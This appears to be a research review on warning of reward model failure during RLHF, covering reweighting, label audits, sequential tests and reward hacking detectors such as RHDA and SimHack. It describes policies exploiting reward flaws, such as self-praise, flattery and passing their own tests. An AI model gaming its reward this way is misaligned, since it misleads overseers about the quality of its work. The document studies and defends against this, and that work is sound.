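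In the main experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons and judged the trained policies. The baseline was usually PPO, the most common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model preferred to a reference response.

| Task | Policy | Baseline | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
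| Summarization | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summarization | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summarization | Pythia 6.9B (GRPO) | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Short chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Short chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7, 2.9 and 1.7 points. The other rows report one run each. PPO generated 300,000 responses, the same number as three rounds of OCRM, so longer training does not explain the summarization gains. Results were similar when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model for both labelling and judging, with win rates of 57.0% for PPO and 70.4% for three rounds of OCRM.

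The extra cost was small. Three rounds took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for PPO, and needed no new labels.

### How much do the weights contribute?

Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001 to control the variance. If the log-probability of a comparison's two responses is 50 nats higher under the current policy than under the labelling policy, this reduces the weight from about 5 × 10²¹ to 1.05.

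The main experiments also used relative weights, which capped the ratio at 10 before flattening. No comparison could then have a weight above 1.0023, and a comparison that had become 50 nats less likely still had a weight of 0.95. If all the weights lie between these values, the effective sample size is above 99.9% of the actual sample size, so retraining with them was almost the same as ordinary retraining on the same labels.

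They compare the exponent to a geometric mean of the token ratios, since responses in the chat task have up to 106 tokens. But a geometric mean over 106 tokens would require an exponent of 1/106, or 0.0094, about nine times as large as the one they use. Even counting the tokens in both responses, the exponent would be 0.0047.

A single-run ablation on summarization separates some of the other changes.

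| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the value network and optimizer | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gained 7.9 points, compared with 9.0 for two rounds of OCRM. The 1.1-point difference is well within the variation between runs. If the moving-reference run changed its reference twice, three rounds of OCRM are the fairer comparison, and the gap is 4.2 points. That could be a real effect, but one run of each is weak evidence.

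*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives evidence that moving the reference matters. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(r̂/β). Making that policy the new reference and repeating multiplies by exp(r̂/β) again, so k rounds should equal one round with a penalty of β/k. The experiments matched this prediction for the reward model's score, but the true reward was significantly higher with the moving reference. The paper attributes the difference to the path training takes. This fits Ackermann and colleagues' finding that weakening PPO's penalty helped but did not match OCRM.

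If the weights were responsible for the gains, making them more unequal should change the results in a consistent way. In another set of two-round runs without the cap, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. At 0.03, the example with a log ratio of 50 has a weight of 4.5, yet the win rate was no higher than at 0.001.

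The experiments lack a control with an exponent of exactly zero, which would retrain the reward model with equal weights. Retraining could help even with equal weights, because two reward models trained on the same labels usually make somewhat different mistakes. A policy that has learned to exploit the first may therefore lose its advantage when the second replaces it.

### Why exact weights were out of reach

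By the exp(KL) rule, 278,496 labels are enough for a divergence of about 12.5 nats. But a comparison contains two responses, and multiplying their ratios doubles the divergence, so the limit is about 6 nats per response. For an effective sample size of 400, the divergence would have to be no more than about 1.6 nats per response.

The policies in these experiments drifted much further, and the paper's plots extend to tens of nats. At 40 nats per response, the exp(KL) rule requires more than 10³⁴ comparisons.

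An exponent as low as 0.001 was not needed to control the variance, however. Under the normal approximation, an exponent of 0.12 at 40 nats would leave an effective sample size of 10%, or about 28,000 comparisons. Even then, the weights would fit the reward model to a policy only about 0.6 nats from the labelling policy, leaving most of the drift uncorrected. With an exponent of 0.001, that distance is 0.00004 nats.

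### Correcting the policy's objective

Xu and colleagues leave the preference model unchanged and train the policy to maximize their doubly robust estimate of how often its responses would beat the labelling policy's. For a labelled comparison between y₁ and y₂, let Z be 1 if the annotator preferred y₁ and 0 otherwise, and let ĝ(a, b) be the predicted probability that a beats b. The comparison contributes

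½[ĝ(y, y₁) + ĝ(y, y₂)] + ½[w(y₁) − w(y₂)] × [Z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)],

averaged over new responses y from the current policy. If the annotator unexpectedly preferred y₁, and the current policy favours y₁ more than y₂, the correction raises the estimate. If the two responses have equal weights, there is no correction.

The estimate compares one response from the current policy with one from the labelling policy, so each density ratio appears separately. By the exp(KL) rule, 278,496 comparisons would therefore be enough for a KL divergence of up to about 12.5 nats per response, twice the limit with OCRM's exact weights.

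Xu and colleagues prove that this estimate is doubly robust if no density ratio exceeds some fixed constant. The 100-token toy language meets this condition, but its largest ratio is 1.4¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁴, so the guarantee has little practical value there.

The estimator was tested on movie reviews. A language model completed five-word openings, a sentiment classifier determined the true preferences, and further training produced the policy to be evaluated. The wrong preference model gave a random number between 0 and 1 for each comparison. The wrong weights used probabilities from the language model before it was trained on reviews. The root-mean-square errors below are for a 7-billion-parameter model.

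| Preference model | Labelling policy's probabilities | Error with 500 comparisons | Error with 3,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.047 | 0.020 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.158 | 0.129 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.259 | 0.092 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.515 | 0.214 |

The second row, where the reward model is wrong and the weights are correct, matches the situation of a developer looking for reward model failure. If the error there were only noise, six times as many comparisons would have reduced it to about 0.064, but it stopped near 0.13, which suggests a lasting bias. The most likely cause is that Xu and colleagues capped the density ratios at 100, which reduces the correction. Inaccurate log-probabilities could also contribute.

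When they trained policies with the estimator, they limited the ratios much more strictly, to between 0.04 and 2.5. In the earlier example with response types A and B, a cap of 2.5 would reduce the correction from −0.16 to −0.05. The trained policies still did well. On dialogue, with the same reward model, GPT-4o mini preferred their responses to PPO's in 57% of comparisons. But the two algorithms differ in several ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the correction.

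The dialogue experiment also tested reward model failure only mildly. PPO tended to exploit overfitted reward models by repeating high-scoring tokens, so Xu and colleagues used a reward model trained for only one pass through the data. They acknowledge that large differences between the policies can still make the estimator unreliable, even with limits on the ratios.

### Adapting to new responses without labels

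Another option is to retrain the reward model on the current policy's responses, using labels generated automatically instead of by people. Ackermann and colleagues tested one such method, which samples ten responses to a prompt, groups them by meaning, and treats a response from the largest group as the winner. Its win rate on summarization averaged 57.1%, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points across runs, compared with 62.9% for PPO.

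*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, a method that doesn't use artificial labels. DIAL trains the reward model on the old comparisons while making its internal representations of old and new responses as similar as possible. A second network, the critic, estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of representations, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match the other. The reward model learns to reduce this distance. Unlike a density ratio, the Wasserstein distance remains meaningful when the two sets don't overlap.

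DIAL was tested during reinforcement learning on 227 prompts from XSTest, a collection of borderline questions such as how to "kill" a Python process. The policy should answer the harmless questions and refuse the harmful ones. After each pass through the prompts, DIAL sampled new responses and adapted the reward model. Across three runs, the true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model and was higher on held-out prompts. This is encouraging, but faster learning on a small set of prompts doesn't show that DIAL stops over-optimization.

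Wu and Choudhury give a bound for the error on new responses:

error on new responses ≤ error on old responses + KW/2,

where W is the Wasserstein distance and K limits how quickly the reward model's score can change as the text changes. The bound is incomplete without a further assumption that true preferences also change gradually. If a tiny edit turns a good answer into a bad one, the reward model can be right about almost every old comparison and wrong about almost every new one, although W is close to zero.

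Training also brings the representations of old and new responses closer together without making the responses themselves more alike. This can help if the new policy has started flattering users, because removing the difference in representations may stop the reward model from rewarding flattery. But if the new policy has started inventing citations, it could give those answers representations like those of the old, honest ones. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the representations can match without the preferences transferring correctly. DIAL would also remove the difference that a developer monitoring drift relies on when testing for unfamiliar outputs.

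### Collecting new labels

Fresh labels avoid these problems because they provide evidence about the new responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of labelling and training with small Pythia models. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. They then trained a new reward model and optimized a policy against it. They repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

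The best results came from training the reward model on the labels from every round and restarting the policy from its original version each time. In the first round, the gold score became negative beyond a divergence of about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergences. No realistic number of old labels would allow reweighting at divergences anywhere near this large.

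Part of the improvement comes from having more labels, since pooling gives the fourth reward model four times as many as the first. But training on only the newest labels also prevented the collapse, even though the first and fourth reward models then had the same number of labels. So it also mattered which policy generated the labeled responses.

The toy case suggests another reason to keep the old labels. When equal numbers of responses from the two policies are pooled, the opposite slopes cancel, leaving a flat line that scores every response at 0.45. This reward model still cannot score the medium response highest, but it no longer pushes the policy towards either bad answer.

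Even with fresh labels, the gains diminished after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. Policies that continued from their previous versions often failed to recover once they had over-optimized, even with a new reward model. OCRM also continues from the current policy, so it could fail to recover too if the retraining comes too late.

Wolf and colleagues also measured how closely the reward model's scores resembled the gold model's, because average scores can hide differences among the highest-scoring responses. They rescaled each set of scores to have mean 0 and variance 1, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For scores a from the reward model and b from the gold model,

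MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b),

where k is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The result is zero when the two distributions are the same. During training, the MMD initially fell as the policy approached the responses covered by the latest labels. It rose again at high KL divergences, most rapidly in the first round.

This measure requires gold scores for the current policy's responses, so it cannot replace fresh labels. It also ignores which scores belong to the same response. If the gold model scores four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the reward model scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1, the reward model ranks every pair wrongly, but the MMD is zero because the two distributions are identical. A developer with the gold scores can detect this reversal by comparing the two scores for each response.

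## How should a warning be built and tested?

Buying fresh labels on the current policy's responses at every checkpoint (saved version of the policy) would be slow and expensive. A developer can instead calculate drift statistics at every checkpoint, which takes little compute, and buy labels only when the policy has changed enough to need a check. The developer then uses the labels to determine whether the reward model has failed.

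*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through an example of a similar design with an agent on a 10 × 10 grid. The developer has 5,000 recorded episodes from a random policy, but the effective sample size (ESS) is too low to evaluate a trained policy. Collecting 200 new episodes near the poorly covered areas triples the lowest ESS to 312 and cuts the 99th percentile of the weights by a factor of five, to 21. The new data only restore coverage in this example, whereas new labels in RLHF would also measure the reward model's error.

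### When to buy labels

| Statistic | Cost at each checkpoint | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the labelling policy | Almost nothing if training already uses a KL penalty | How far the policy has moved |
| Response length and highest scores | Almost nothing | Crude exploits and rare, enormous scores |
| Rare tokens or Mahalanobis outliers | One pass through a frozen model | Unfamiliar kinds of response |
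| Ensemble disagreement | One pass through each extra reward model | Responses whose quality the old labels leave uncertain |
| Weighted residual on old labels | One pass of the held-out labelled responses through the current policy | The error itself, if drift is small |

The KL divergence usually keeps growing, so an alarm with a single threshold would go off once and stay on. It makes more sense to buy a batch of labels each time the square root of the divergence grows by a set amount, because Gao and colleagues found that the gold score changes smoothly with that square root. With a spacing of 1, the developer would buy labels at 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats. A sudden change in any of the other statistics could trigger an extra batch.

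Some failures barely affect any of these statistics, so the developer should also set a maximum number of training steps between batches. The ESS is a poor trigger because it would be low for most of the run. It is more useful for deciding whether the weighted residual is precise enough to use.

### How many labels?

At each check, the developer draws a random sample of the current policy's responses, has people label them, and tests whether the mean residual is zero. This is the audit that worked well for Landesberg and Narayan. If the residuals have standard deviation σ, the number of labels needed to detect a mean error of δ is

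n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ².

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real error of size δ. With σ = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 196 labels.

| Mean error to detect | Labels if σ = 0.25 | Labels if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 49 | 196 |
| 0.05 | 196 | 784 |
| 0.02 | 1,225 | 4,900 |

The last column is close to what a developer should expect from human comparisons, where each label is 0 or 1. If the reward model gives the two responses nearly equal scores, the residual is about +0.5 or -0.5.

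Unlike reweighting, this test needs the same number of labels however far the policy has drifted.

The developer should subtract the mean residual on held-out labels from the old policy, because a uniform error is harmless. Estimating this baseline from 2,000 labels adds little noise and raises the number of fresh labels needed from 196 to about 217.

A confirmed error does not prove that training is doing harm, so the developer can also use the labels to compare the true reward at two checkpoints. This takes more labels than confirming the error does. If the labels have a standard deviation of 0.4, detecting a fall of 0.05 in the average true reward takes about 1,000 labels at each checkpoint.

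### Checking more than once

If a developer repeats a test with a 5% false alarm rate throughout training, the chance of at least one false alarm rises above 5%. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated this effect for medical researchers who test the same growing dataset at regular intervals. If two treatments are equally good, the chance of finding at least one "significant" difference is 14% after 5 tests, 19% after 10 and 37% after 100. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, notes that someone who waits for a significant result is certain to get one eventually.

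The problem is worse when the policy is changing. Labels from step 100 describe the policy at step 100, so the developer needs a new sample for each check. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

The simplest correction is a stricter threshold. For ten tests on the same growing dataset, Pocock recommends a significance level of 1.06% instead of 5%. For ten independent tests, a level of 0.5% keeps the overall false alarm rate below 5%, but each check then needs about 333 labels instead of 196.

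The threshold can also vary over time. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* describes the O'Brien–Fleming rule, which sets a very strict threshold in early tests and relaxes it to about p = 0.04 by the last of five. This pattern might suit RLHF, where over-optimization usually appears after a period of real improvement. But drift statistics determine when the checks happen, so the developer may not know in advance how many there will be. Alpha-spending methods, which the guidance also covers, allow unevenly spaced tests by using up the permitted false alarm rate as data accumulate.

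Sequential tests go further and let the developer look at any time. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed one for models already in use. It computes an upper confidence limit U on the model's average loss under the original conditions, and a lower limit L_t on its average loss since monitoring began. The alarm goes off when

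L_t > U + ε,

where ε is the largest increase the developer will tolerate. L_t is a *confidence sequence*, which means that it has a high probability of being correct at every time simultaneously. The chance of ever raising a false alarm therefore stays below a chosen limit, however often the developer looks.

The test responds only to harmful changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a classifier on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. Only one of the distortions, moving the digits within the image, consistently triggered the alarm, although to a person it looks like the mildest.

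The method requires a loss with fixed limits. Bradley–Terry scores are unbounded, so a developer could instead use the share of comparisons the reward model gets wrong, or the difference between the annotator's choice and the predicted probability.

The average error since monitoring began is also slow to react. Suppose the reward model has no error for the first 200 labels and then overrates responses by 0.10. The average crosses a tolerance of 0.05 only after another 200 labels, even if the developer can measure it perfectly. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe an alternative that starts a new test at every step, for example with each batch of labels, and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. If each test has a 1% false alarm rate, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 100 steps.

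### Combining many scores with few labels

Scoring another response with the reward model costs very little compared with labelling it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use a large number of such predictions without trusting them. For n labelled and N unlabelled responses from the current policy, the estimate of the true reward is

(1/N) Σ r̂(unlabelled) + (1/n) Σ (r − r̂)(labelled).

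This is the doubly robust estimator with every weight equal to 1, because the labelled responses come from the policy under evaluation. The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(σₑ²/n + σ_f²/N),

where σₑ is the standard deviation of the residuals and σ_f is that of the predictions. It becomes reliable as both samples grow, whether or not the predictions are accurate. Bad predictions only make it wider.

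Suppose the labels have a standard deviation of 0.4, the residuals 0.25 and the predictions 0.3. With 200 labels alone, the standard error is 0.028. Adding 10,000 unlabelled scores reduces it to 0.018, about what 500 labels would give. Detecting a fall of 0.05 in true reward then takes a little over 400 labels at each checkpoint instead of 1,000.

But the extra scores do nothing for the test of the reward model itself. Its mean error is the second term of the estimate, which uses only labelled responses. To measure that error with fewer human labels, the developer needs another predictor, such as a stronger language model judge with score g. The residual splits into two parts:

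r − r̂ = (g − r̂) + (r − g).

Only the second part needs human labels, so the developer can average the first over thousands of responses. If r − g has a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.25, the number of human labels required falls from 196 to about 70.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains why the human labels are still necessary. Language model judges tend to give similar scores to different answers and to avoid the extremes of the scale, so their average is biased no matter how many responses they score.

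Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine this estimate with the sequential test in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They monitored a small language model as it answered questions, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled answers per step. From step 200, they added questions that the model could not answer. Its error rate, averaged from the start, crossed the permitted limit at step 280.

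The alarm came at about step 500 with predictions and step 530 with labels alone. It came earlier with a better predictor. When GPT-4.1 supplied the predictions and the method adjusted how much to rely on them, the alarm came at step 450 on average, 250 labels after the change. With a 3-billion-parameter predictor, it came at step 509. The default settings allow a 25% chance of a false alarm, and lowering that chance would make the delays longer.

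The method is close to what a reward model monitor would need, but nobody was training the question-answering model against the judge. If a policy learned to exploit the stronger judge, the human labels would still correct the estimate, but the estimate would become less precise.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of the method to AI evaluation assume that earlier preferences do not influence what people label next. A developer can easily violate this assumption by collecting extra labels wherever the reward model failed last time, and would then need one of the newer versions that allow for that influence.

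### Scoring the warning

A warning is useful if it comes before the true reward starts to fall. For a run in which the reward model fails, let t* be the step at which the smoothed true reward peaks. The *lead time* is t* minus the step of the alarm. If people take two days to label a batch and training runs for 100 steps in that time, the alarm is counted as coming 100 steps after the batch was sampled.

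Lead time alone is a bad measure, because an alarm that always goes off at step 1 would get the best possible score. The warning also must not go off in healthy runs, in which the true reward never falls far below its previous peak. False alarms should be counted separately for the two stages, because a false alarm from the drift statistics uses up one batch of labels, while one from the labels may stop a good training run.

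Showing that false alarms are rare takes many runs. A warning that raises no alarms in 20 healthy runs could still raise them in as many as 14% of healthy runs (the upper 95% confidence limit). It would take 59 healthy runs without an alarm to show, at the same confidence, that the rate is below 5%. Checkpoints from the same run can't substitute for separate runs because they are too similar.

A late alarm does less harm if the developer has saved earlier checkpoints and can go back to the best one. So it is also worth reporting how much true reward the developer loses by following the warning, compared with stopping at t*. This measure penalizes alarms that are too early as well as too late.

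The warning should outperform simpler methods: a threshold on the KL divergence, a threshold on response length, and stopping every run at the same step. For a fair comparison, the developer should set every threshold on one group of runs so that each method has the same false alarm rate, and then measure performance on another group.

A stronger baseline is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same labels with different random seeds. To make the reward more cautious, Coste and colleagues trained five such models and used either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a multiple of their variance.

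With best-of-n sampling, neither method over-optimized even at n = 12,500 with a quarter of the labels flipped, but the plain average of the five scores did. With reinforcement learning, both methods still needed a small KL penalty of 0.01, while a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

These results suggest that ensemble members disagree about many of the responses that a policy would exploit. But the experiments used disagreement to change the reward and did not test it as an alarm. Such an alarm would also miss errors that all the members share. In the toy case with short, medium and long responses, five straight-line reward models trained on the same data would all learn the same upward slope and score the long response highest.

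### Runs with a known onset

To measure lead time, researchers need runs in which they know when the reward stopped being reliable. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) created such runs by adding a known flaw to the reward. In its environment, CHERRL, a 27-billion-parameter judge gives each response a clean score, and a second judge adds 0.5 if the response has an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The 4-billion-parameter policy trains on the total.

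They tried four features on two tasks, instruction following (VerInstruct) and medical questions (HealthBench). The policy learned to exploit the added flaw in six of the eight runs. They placed the onset of exploitation where two signals had both passed a threshold: the gap between the total and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature. Because the thresholds are arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and used the most common result.

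The table also gives estimates from RHDA, a detector built as a language model agent that reads the training logs. RHDA has access to the prompts, responses, grading criteria and total scores, but not the clean scores or the added flaw.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset step (range over thresholds) | RHDA's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
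| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

The best version of RHDA was off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. The run with a fixed format, where the exploit emerged gradually, accounted for 82 of those steps. General-purpose coding agents were off by a total of 198 to 420 steps. Simpler monitors, which read a few responses and their reasoning at fixed intervals, missed three of the six runs. RHDA costs only about five cents per run.

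However, RHDA read each log after training had finished. It usually compared early responses with late ones, found a suspicious pattern, and traced it back to where it began. At step 80 of a live run, there are no late responses to compare, so these errors are weak evidence about lead time. The comparison also leaves out the two runs without hacking, so it doesn't measure the false alarm rate.

The onset times are still useful for planning. The policy first exploited features that had often accompanied good answers early in training, probably because training rewarded them along with the good answers. With labels every 100 steps, a developer would not have detected the first two onsets until the next check.

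CHERRL could also test the methods based on old labels. The clean judge could stand in for the true reward and label responses from the starting policy. The test would then be whether the weighted residual detects the added flaw as the policy changes.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict the onset of loophole exploitation before training begins. They recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. In most runs, the model could earn full reward by passing tests it wrote itself. They define the onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploit the loophole.

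For each problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities that the model solves it, exploits the loophole, or does neither. At each step, it draws a batch of outcomes and updates the probabilities for every problem, using effects learned from real runs. After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the onset of exploitation in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training set-ups it had not seen.

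| Prediction method | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of each set-up | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Both methods had zero error on one of the eight set-ups. Hacking probably never reached one half there, and in such cases the onset is set to the last step. Without that set-up, the simulator still does better, with an average error of 12.9% compared with 26.9% for the other method. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while one run of the larger model takes about 49.

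The order of the problems had a large effect on the onset of hacking, while the starting rate of hacking did not determine the onset. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four orderings, then tested them in real training. With these orderings, the onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings.

SimHack needs example runs with the same loophole and a way to recognize the exploit, so it can't warn of an unknown flaw in a reward model. For a known flaw, the developer could use SimHack to decide when to collect the first labels, but would need to schedule them well before the predicted onset, since half of the responses already exploit the loophole by the onset.

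### The missing comparison

A limited literature search found no study that tracks the ESS, coverage or doubly robust corrections while a policy trains against a learned reward model and tests how well they detect the reward model's failure, though one may exist. In the closest work found, Schweisthal and colleagues measured the ESS as best-of-N selection became stronger. It fell to about 10 at N = 512, where only 0.5% of the problems had any weight. They used the ESS to check whether their estimates had enough data, but did not test whether it could predict reward model failure.

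The experiments of Wolf and colleagues would be a good starting point for a detection study because their gold model can score every checkpoint and their policies are small enough to train many times. The study would also need several dozen healthy runs, perhaps trained with a stronger KL penalty or a more accurate reward model.

At each checkpoint, the researchers would record the drift statistics, the weighted residual on held-out labels, and the mean residual on about 200 fresh gold labels. They could compare how early each one gives a warning at the same false alarm rate. With exact weights, the weighted residual would probably become too noisy within the first few nats, so the study should also include weights based on a summary such as response length. If those weights gave no earlier warning than response length alone, the held-out labels would not be improving the warning.
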